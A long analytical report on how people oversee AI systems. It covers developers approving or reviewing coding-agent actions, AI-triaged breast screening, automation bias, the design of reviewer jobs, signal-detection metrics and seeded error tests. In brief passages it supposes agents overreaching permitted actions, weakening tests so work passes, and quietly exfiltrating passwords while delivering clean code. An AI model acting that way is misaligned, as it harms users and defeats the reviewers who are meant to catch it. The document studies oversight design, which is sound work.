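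Yan also had some participants write rules in advance about what the agent could do. In an analysis of the first 94 participants, the 16 who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. The size of the gap is uncertain because so few people wrote rules, but an organisation shouldn't assume that asking users for rules will solve the problem.

How often people catch problems evidently depends on the setting, but an automated check seems better suited than a person to screening hundreds of routine commands. The evidence is much weaker for leaving a rare, irreversible change to the check alone, particularly when a person has information that the check lacks.

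### How developers oversee agents in practice

Approving commands is only one way to supervise an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing things it must never delete. They also planned the work with the agent, sometimes watched it work, and reviewed the result.

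Developers rarely watched the agent closely as it worked. Most gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. When they noticed a mistake midway, some found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it. They put more effort into reviewing the finished code, especially when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent work without restrictions on a prototype.

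Even in this final review, developers took shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and reviewed the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject well enough to judge.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. Some are easier to defend than others. A person can review tests much faster than the code they cover, but the agent should not be free to weaken the tests. Approving a plan saves time if the agent keeps to it, so it makes sense for the agent to ask again before departing from it. The last shortcut is the most worrying because developers check least where they are least likely to notice an error by accident. A company could send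 such work to someone who knows the subject.

Reviewing the finished code also misses harm that the agent does along the way. An agent could send a file of passwords to an outside server and still deliver code that looks perfect. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited agents' actions.

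Warning developers about the dangers may not help much. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice often approved some type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably does not make people careless, and the survey cannot establish what caused the gap. Its participants were volunteers who reported their own habits, and some types of action may have been harmless in their work.

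People can supervise an agent without approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been saving their attention for moments when something looked wrong. This approach may miss some mistakes. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, developers noticed trouble partly from crude signs such as an unusually long run, which a quick, quiet mistake would not produce.

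### Letting a risk score allocate the reviewers

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could direct some of that effort to the scans that needed it most. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist read it (low or intermediate risk) or two did (high risk). Lund University adds that the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

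About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 100 scans, 90 were read once and ten were read twice, so they needed about 110 readings instead of 200. This 45% reduction in readings is close to the 44.3% reduction in workload that the trial reported.

The programme did not find fewer cancers as a result. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 with standard double reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that a later analysis put the increase at 29%.

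Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some would never have harmed the patient. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect and which doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results for almost 106,000 women, whom the trial had assigned at random to one method or the other:

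| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The trial met its aim of showing that the AI method was no more than 20% worse on interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 compared with 89), but Gommers and colleagues report this only as a descriptive result. ICT&health's headline about fewer aggressive cancers therefore goes further than the statistics allow.

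The software in the trial both allocated the readers and marked suspicious areas, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Other programmes may see different results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* stresses that the benefits depend on the tool and on how a programme uses it. It also describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

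MASAI's radiologists had a more useful task than the developers approving commands. They examined the scan itself rather than simply approving the software's verdict, and a trained reader can often see a cancer that the software has missed. A wrong risk score could remove the second reader, but one radiologist still read every scan. A hospital could do the same with drug orders by having one pharmacist check every order and a second check only those with a high risk score. It would first need to test the score on its own past cases, because dangerous orders with low scores would get only one check.

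### When a person and AI do better than either alone

Organisations often assume that having a person review an AI system's output will not make the results worse. To test this, researchers have to compare the performance of the person alone, the system alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, as Hedges' *g*, so that experiments with different scales could be compared.

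On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single study, with the same experimental design, illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
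|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they fixed when they changed the AI's answers.

A little arithmetic shows why this becomes harder as systems improve. Let *a* be the share of the system's answers that are right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review improves accuracy only if

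(1 − a) × c > a × s

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the system's wrong answers. If the system is right 73% of the time, he can wrongly change up to 18% of its right answers before he does more harm than good. If it is right 95% of the time, he can wrongly change only 2.6%. This calculation counts all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Someone who prevents one fatal overdose by questioning ten safe doses has done well, even though his accuracy has fallen.

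The 2024 analysis mostly covered older AI systems, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). This loss shrank to 0.20 when the researchers removed outlying experiments.

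AI agents did most of the work for this second analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so mistakes may remain. The experiments also differ widely, so an average across writing, diagnosis and programming cannot predict what will happen in one hospital.

Both analyses suggest that dividing the work between a person and AI may be better than having the person review complete decisions. In the 2024 collection, people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. In the 2026 collection, combinations that divided the work did better. This is a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for experiments to test it. Computer scientists have developed methods for *learning to defer*, a way of dividing work in which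 a system learns which cases to pass to a person. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) discusses these methods alongside a large body of experiments that usually fail to find that people and AI together beat the better of the two.

Before an organisation makes review compulsory, it can run the same three-way comparison on a sample of its own cases. If reviewers make the results worse, it could ask them to overrule the system only when they can name a fact the system lacked. A nurse who knows that a patient phoned yesterday with new symptoms could still act on that, but a colleague who only feels that the score is too high would first have to look for evidence.

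## Designing the reviewer's job

In a hypothetical benefits office, a program compares claimants' declared income with payroll records and proposes to stop payments to those who seem to earn too much. An experienced officer reviews 60 of these proposals a day. About one in 100 is wrong, usually because the program has merged the records of two people with the same name. If someone told her that a file contained a mistake, she would find it in a minute or two. Whether she finds it without that warning, among 59 other files, depends a good deal on how the office has arranged her work.

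### Why a competent reviewer misses rare errors

Attention fades when people watch for something that seldom happens, and telling them to concentrate harder will not change that for long. Gaube and colleagues consider people poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they cannot stay vigilant. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering.

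Rare errors are hard to catch even in the first minutes of a shift. Jeremy Wolfe and other psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one, which they call the *low-prevalence effect*. Some of this effect may come from sound reasoning. Suppose the officer notices an odd date that is ten times as common in wrong proposals as in right ones. If one proposal in ten were wrong, the date would raise the chance of a mistake to 53%, and she would certainly look further. If one in 100 were wrong, the date would raise the chance to only 9%, so she would usually find nothing when she looked further.

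By the cost rule for alerts, the reviewer should still check if wrongly stopping a payment does more than about ten times the harm of a wasted check, as it surely does when the payment covers someone's rent. But the claimant bears that harm, while she mainly notices the time she wastes. Breaks may restore her attention, but mistakes will be just as rare afterward, so rest alone cannot solve this part of the problem.

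Production targets often make this problem worse. Gaube and colleagues warn of targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them. If the officer has to finish 60 files in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each. Suppose approving a proposal takes those eight minutes, but rejecting one takes 40 because she has to telephone an employer and write a justification. If she rejects two proposals in a day, she finishes only 52 files. She then looks slow to her manager, which gives her a reason not to look for a third mistake.

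### Automation bias among professionals

The officer also reads each file after the program has proposed a conclusion, which exposes her to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that measured the effect of this bias in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Consulting ChatGPT's suggestions was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service.

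Half of the physicians received suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six suggestions. Physicians who received flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on those cases.

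The trial is small and so far only a preprint. Its comparison group received good advice, so it can't show that bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that does suggest this, since wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy below baseline.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. A benefits office would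 therefore catch more mistakes if its most senior officers did the review, but they would probably still approve many.

In both experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than the benefits program's advice is. It was wrong in half of the cases for one group of physicians and in 30% of the later mammograms, so the participants had more chances to become suspicious than the officer has. But no real patient depended on their answers, so neither experiment gives a figure an office could apply to its own staff.

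### Five conditions for catching an error

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for a person to oversee a system effectively. The person needs *causal power*, the ability to change what the system does or its effects, and *epistemic access*, enough knowledge to see the risk and know what would reduce it. The person also needs *self-control*, which includes being able to stay attentive, and *fitting intentions*, or wanting to reduce the risk. They argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. By this standard, before an office blames the officer for a wrong decision, it has to ask whether it gave her the power and knowledge to prevent it.

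Gaube and colleagues make these conditions practical enough for a manager to check at the officer's desk. They divide epistemic access into three steps: the relevant information must be available, the reviewer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. For causal power, she must be able to intervene and a feasible intervention must exist. Self-control and intentions are not listed separately, but attention and motivation affect what she notices, and her ability to intervene includes her willingness to act.

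| Condition | How the benefits officer could fail | What the office could change |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | The screen shows total income but not the payroll entries behind it | Show each entry with the employer and date of birth |
| She notices it | The two dates of birth are on different pages | Put them side by side and mark any mismatch |
| She interprets it correctly | She takes the mismatch for a typing error | Train her on past cases of merged records |
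| She is able to intervene | Only a supervisor can reject a proposal | Give her permission to reject it herself |
| The intervention is feasible | The payment stops at midnight, before she can reach the employer | Keep paying until she has decided |

A mistake survives if any of these five steps fails. Suppose the officer has a 90% chance of passing each step once she has passed the one before. She then corrects only 59% of the wrong proposals (0.9^5). If she needs approval from a supervisor who agrees to one request in ten, the office will correct at most 10% of the wrong proposals, however carefully she reads. Money spent on a better screen would be wasted until the office removed this limit.

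### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to reduce automation bias is to hide the program's proposal until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* that such designs can reduce overreliance on AI. Later work has made it less clear that judging first leads to better decisions.

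Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, varied whether 70 US physicians saw analysis from a chatbot built on GPT-4 before or after making their own diagnoses. One group of 43 physicians diagnosed each written case with conventional resources before seeing the AI's analysis. The other 27 saw the AI's analysis first. Both groups then received a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, and could revise their answers.

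| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and Everett and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a ten-point gap. Physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would matter most to a patient. Judging first therefore brought no benefit here and may have done harm. But the AI alone scored at least as well as anyone who used it, so following it was a good strategy. Because its advice was mostly right, the trial provides little evidence about whether judging first helps people catch wrong advice.

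When reviewers judge a case before seeing the advice, they leave a useful record, because the office can see each decision that the advice changed. In Everett and colleagues' trial, scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. An office that shows the advice first cannot make this comparison.

The machine's answer also has to be independent of the reviewer's. When physicians went first, they pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the chatbot's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the chatbot went first. The physicians' answers seem to have influenced the chatbot's, so its agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. The benefits program should therefore make its proposal without access to the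 officer's decision.

Physicians who judged first took about a minute longer per case, though the difference was not statistically significant. An extra minute on each of 60 files would add an hour to the officer's day. The real increase is probably larger, since she now does much of the work that the program was meant to save. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in workshops with 12 people who had grading experience. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They could not finish that way, and many found it frustrating. Judging first is easier to justify for a few serious decisions than for a whole day's files.

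### Evidence in place of a recommendation

A program can also show the officer the evidence without proposing what to do. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two approaches in an online experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants decided whether a particular theme was present among 16 words. Some had no help. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some of them also got an explanation or a tool for exploring other interpretations. Another group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

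The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in their ability to tell real themes from false ones. But those who saw a recommendation had a lower threshold: they needed less evidence before saying a theme was present. The shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. People who saw only the evidence had a threshold close to that of people without help. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but seeing a recommendation still lowered their threshold.

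If the officer reacted in the same way, she would need less evidence to agree that a claimant earns too much. She might make the same number of mistakes overall, but more people would wrongly lose their payments and fewer would wrongly keep them. An office that tracked only her accuracy would not notice the change. But a lower threshold is not necessarily worse. Benk and Miller's participants were generally reluctant to say that a theme was present, and a lower threshold can help someone who is too cautious. Whether the officer needs one depends on which mistake does more harm.

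Participants took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with a plain one. At those speeds, a person makes 74 decisions an hour instead of 125. The slower process would give an office a steadier threshold, but this experiment found no gain in accuracy.

Another version gives the reviewer the best arguments on both sides. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could discuss it with a language model that was right on three questions out of four. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were 73% accurate overall, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant, and both groups would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answers. Those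 who read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

Their second study shows that simply asking people to check a model's answers may not improve accuracy. A new group of 106 freelancers each read a model's answers to 48 such questions, which were again right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online, or roughly 16 hours per person. Their final accuracy was about 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer unread. The research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

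Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and confirming each one may have made the freelancers more confident in the conclusion. The officer could do the same by confirming that the employer exists, the salary is correct and the dates match, without checking whether the salary belongs to this claimant. Half of the freelancers had a list of suggested questions to research, written by the model, but it did not help. Experts considered only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful. A checklist based on mistakes the office has already found would be a better starting point.

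Sterz and colleagues describe a compromise between a recommendation and evidence alone. The program produces a shortlist that has a known probability, say 95%, of containing the right answer. If the list has only one answer, the program accepts it automatically. If there are several, a person chooses. For some tasks, people who had to choose from the shortlist were more accurate than those with a free choice. But nobody checks the cases with a single answer, and even a careful reviewer cannot pick the right answer if it is missing from the list.

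### Written reasons and second opinions

Many organisations require a written reason when someone overrides a system but not when they approve its output. This discourages disagreement, just as the production target does. The office could ask for a reason in both cases, but an officer who has to justify an approval will probably list the facts that support it, and Recchia and colleagues' results with freelancers suggest that gathering support can entrench a mistake. Asking her for the strongest fact against the proposal might work better. This is an inference from their result, so the office should try it on a small scale first. If the answer takes a minute, asking for it in one file out of five would add 12 minutes to her day.

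A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, provided the two judge independently. If each catches half of the wrong proposals and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and mostly trusts it, the figure may stay close to 50% while the work still doubles. Two reviewers who struggle with the same kind of mistake will also catch less than 75%. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that each would leave responsibility to the other. One reviewer should therefore own the final decision, and the second should record a verdict before seeing the first one's. Since a second review is expensive, it makes sense to reserve it for high-risk cases, as the Swedish breast screening trial did.

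Other AI models can act as a cheaper second opinion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each piece of advice, a coloured traffic light and a rating produced by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

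This is encouraging, although the trial cannot separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure, and the true gain could be very small. The lights also give people one more machine output to depend on. If all the models make the same mistake, a green light could make bad advice more convincing. For the benefits office, a simple rule that flags two different dates of birth would be easier to verify than another model's output.

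### Protected time, rotation and rewards

The officer with a target of 60 files needs either a lower target or less work per rejection. If she rejects two proposals a day at 40 minutes each, the office could set the target at 52. Alternatively, it could separate finding mistakes from correcting them, as one of Faas and colleagues' workshop groups did in its design. The officer would then mark a proposal as doubtful in the same eight minutes and pass it to a colleague, who would make the telephone calls. The extra work would take the colleague about an hour a day (two rejections at 32 minutes each). The office would spend the same total time, but the officer would no longer fall behind whenever she finds a mistake.

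Paying people to be accurate seems to be a weaker remedy. After the first 67 freelancers in their second study had finished, Recchia and colleagues offered the remaining 39 a $15 bonus for most of the questions they answered correctly. Accuracy was 72% to 74% before the change and 74% to 75% after it. The researchers also changed the instructions and did not assign the bonus at random, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that money adds little when people lack the knowledge to recognise an error. It is weaker evidence about the officer, who has the knowledge but loses time by using it.

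Rotation deals with vigilance more directly. An officer could review proposals for part of the day and handle ordinary claims for the rest, which would also keep up the skills she needs to judge the program's work. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but an office can't infer from that how long a turn should be. It would have to compare the mistakes its officers catch early and late in a turn. Rotation also requires training more people, each of whom sees fewer mistakes to learn from.

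Participants in Faas and colleagues' study gave other reasons to vary the work. Some felt useless, bored or tired while checking the AI's marks. One felt bad about taking points away from students. Another was more satisfied because he was looking for students the AI had failed unfairly. Their designs included filters for important cases, reminders to take a break, and ways to share odd answers with colleagues. Two groups left out the "accept" button beside each answer because it encouraged people to grade every one.

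Faas and colleagues used the workshops and a theory of work design to derive 12 considerations for people who build such screens. These include variety, a clear role, feedback, contact with colleagues and freedom to choose the order of work. The workshops show what 12 young academics wanted after one short task. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether the proposed screens helped anyone find more errors. Some of the wishes could also do harm. For example, several participants wanted the AI to behave like a friendly colleague, which Faas and colleagues acknowledge may increase bias.

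### Authority to stop the system

Suppose the officer finds three merged records in one morning. She can correct those files, but if the program started merging records after an update, her colleagues are probably approving many more like them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish *real-time* oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, in which someone watches for patterns and can retrain or redesign the system. The officer does real-time oversight, so she needs a way to reach someone with systemic oversight who will respond before the next batch goes out.

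How much power a reviewer needs depends on the possible harm. Sterz and colleagues say a worker beside a factory robot might need a stop button, while someone who reviews a program's advice on university applications may only need to disregard it and report the problem. They also warn of *pseudo-options*, which only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button or a reviewer's action that the organisation ignores.

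Having no real choice may also affect how people see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those with one. This finding is about perceptions and does not show that people with a choice prevent more crashes. Still, an officer who believes her decisions change nothing has little reason to read the file.

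The benefits office could let any officer hold a single file without asking. After three similar mistakes in a day, the officer could pause all proposals of that type until a technician replies. If the program makes 200 such proposals a day and each delay costs the office £20, an unnecessary one-day pause costs about £4,000, some of which the office may recover later. If the update has made one proposal in ten wrong, failing to pause leaves 20 people a day without money they are entitled to.

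Some pauses will turn out to be unnecessary, and managers have to accept this beforehand. If they reprimand the first officer who pauses the program unnecessarily, the others will learn not to use the button, and it will become another pseudo-option.

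## Testing whether human review catches errors

An office can give its reviewers clear screens, enough time and the power to stop the system, and still not know whether they catch mistakes. Its software probably records how often they agree with the program and how long they take. The office can use these figures to spot possible problems, but not to confirm that the review works.

### Why agreement and speed are only warning signs

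In an invented example, officers in another benefits office review 1,000 decisions by a program that approves or refuses claims. Of these decisions, 40 are wrong. The officers change 30 decisions, correcting 12 errors and replacing 18 right decisions with wrong ones. The review therefore raises the number of errors from 40 to 46 (40 − 12 + 18).

A manager would see that the officers overrode the program 3% of the time, but not whether the changes helped. The rate would be the same if all 30 changes had been corrections, which would leave 10 errors, or if all 30 had been mistakes, which would leave 70. The final decisions were 95.4% accurate, which is worse than the program's own 96% but could sound reassuring to someone who didn't compare the two.

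*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. None of these figures measures whether people followed the advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

Time per decision is most informative when it is very short. If an officer needs two minutes to read a file but approves most files within ten seconds, she cannot have checked those files. But a slow officer may still check poorly, since 20 minutes of research per answer did not help the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study.

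### Measuring the net effect

The office can find out whether the review helps without finding all 40 errors. The 970 decisions that nobody changed contain the same errors with or without a reviewer, so experts need to judge only the 30 changes. They should see both versions of each decision without knowing which one was the officer's. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce errors and biases, and the office can check for them this way with little effort.

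One batch is too small to show whether the review helps or harms. If 12 of 30 changes were right, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%, and the review would reduce errors if that share were above 50%. If more batches brought the total to 120 right changes out of 300, the range would narrow to about 34% to 46%, and it would be clear that the review was adding errors.

This count treats all errors as equally bad. Even if the review spoils 18 right decisions for every 12 wrong ones it corrects, it still does more good than harm if a correction matters more than one and a half times as much as a spoiled decision. Wrongly refusing someone help with the rent is probably worse than wrongly paying it for a month, so the office should count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately.

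### Sensitivity and threshold

The net effect does not show what the office should change, because the officers may be unable to tell right decisions from wrong ones, or they may notice problems but hesitate to act. Signal detection theory separates these two faults.

Suppose each file arouses some degree of suspicion in the officer. Wrong decisions arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. She changes a decision when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her *sensitivity*, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, she cannot tell the groups apart. Her *decision threshold*, c, is how far this threshold lies above the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means she needs a lot of evidence before she changes a decision.

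The calculation needs two rates. H is now the share of the program's errors that officers change, which is 12 of 40, or 30%. F is the share of its right decisions that they change, which is 18 of 960, or 1.9%. The function Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, where 50% is at zero, 30% at −0.52 and 1.9% at −2.08. With the formulas that Benk and Miller use:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) = −0.52 + 2.08 = 1.56

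c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)] = −0.5 × (−0.52 − 2.08) = 1.30

A low d′ calls for better information, such as payroll entries side by side or training on past errors. If c is too high, officers need to be readier to intervene, and the office can help by lowering production targets or letting them reject a decision without a supervisor. The same formulas, run backwards, predict what each change would do:

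| Officers | d′ | c | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they are now | 1.56 | 1.30 | 12 | 18 | 46 |
| Readier to intervene | 1.56 | 0.80 | 20 | 55 | 75 |
| Slower to intervene | 1.56 | 2.04 | 4 | 2 | 38 |
| With better information | 2.50 | 1.30 | 19 | 5 | 26 |

Asking officers to intervene more often would increase the total number of errors, though a manager who knew only that they miss 70% of errors would probably do so. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, and the officers cannot yet tell them apart well enough. Even the best threshold at their present sensitivity would leave 38 errors, barely fewer than with no review. Their current threshold would be about right if missing an error did three times as much harm as wrongly changing a right decision. If it did ten times as much harm, they should intervene more often.

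These results are approximate because the formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. Hofer and Schwaninger found systematic departures from the standard pattern in airport baggage screening data, and they recommend reporting a second measure, A′, beside d′. Z has no finite value for 0% or 100%, so the office should always report the raw counts too.

### Placing known errors in normal work

To calculate H, the office has to know which decisions were wrong. Experts could judge a sample of the approved ones, but a random 200 of the 970 would contain only about six errors. A *seeded test* avoids this problem by placing a known error in a reviewer's normal work and checking whether she catches it.

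The idea is older than AI. Schwaninger and Wales write in *One year later* that its basic principles predate airport security screening, and they cite a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection. Airports now use it on a large scale under the name *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer reports it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets detailed rules for these systems, and an office could copy many of those rules.

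The office begins by choosing realistic errors. The best source is mistakes that experts have already found in the program's work, such as a file that combines two people's records. The office should also include rare errors that would do serious harm, and both easy and hard cases. A colleague who knows the work but not the answers can try the cases first, so that the office can remove any errors that nobody could detect from the information on the screen.

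Each seed has to be harmless even if the officer approves it. The office can use a copy of an old file with the names changed, and block it from the systems that send letters and payments. It should check that the block works before the first seed goes out, since a missed seed that stopped a real person's rent would be worse than not testing the review at all.

The officer may know that seeds exist, but not when one will appear. The Commission's rules forbid any sign that a threat image is coming, and require the positions of threats to be evenly distributed across the image. If the system shows images of whole bags, its library must be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same image again within 12 months. Only authorised people may manage the system. In the benefits office, a technician could insert seeds at random times and keep the list from supervisors, who might drop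 hints.

After the officer responds, the system removes the seed. Airport screeners then have to examine the bag again without the added threat, because the passenger may be carrying a real one. The office should give every seed a hidden number and check each evening that it has removed as many as it inserted. It also has to keep seeds out of its statistics and any data it uses to retrain the program.

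The officer then gets feedback. One airport system shows screeners a message when they catch a threat it added to an image, miss one, or raise an alarm when it had added nothing. In the first two cases, the image appears with the message. Similarly, the benefits officer could see the file with the two dates of birth marked. Without feedback, she might never learn that she had missed anything.

### What airports have learned

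*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of these tests. It covers 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It tests whether a screener's score was consistent and whether it predicted how well the screener would find a real weapon.

For the second question, they compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose seeded score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item. However, seeded scores were higher than scores in the covert tests, where screeners found 79% of the items. An office whose officers catch 60% of seeds may therefore catch a smaller share of real errors.

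Consistency depended on the number of seeds. *Reliability* here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Buser and colleagues cite a minimum of 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. These are the numbers of seeds each screener needed:

| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year |
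|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers rose because screeners began catching about nine in ten seeds, which left little difference between screeners to measure. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

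*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) shows how much the choice of seeds matters. In the study, 333 screeners of cabin bags saw a standard set of images and caught nearly all of them. Even with months of data, the correlation between a screener's scores in different periods never exceeded 0.58. Another 74 screeners, who worked on checked bags, saw harder images selected by experts. The correlation between their scores on odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

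Hofer and Schwaninger also found that some cabin screeners raised no alarms on bags without a seed, while one raised alarms on 19% of them. A few of those alarms may have been correct, but people who raise many alarms will catch more seeds without being better at recognising threats. The checked-bag system allowed for this by including harmless bags among its test images. The benefits office can find out how many correct decisions its officers change to wrong ones by including correctly decided files in its tests, or by using the experts' verdicts on changed decisions.

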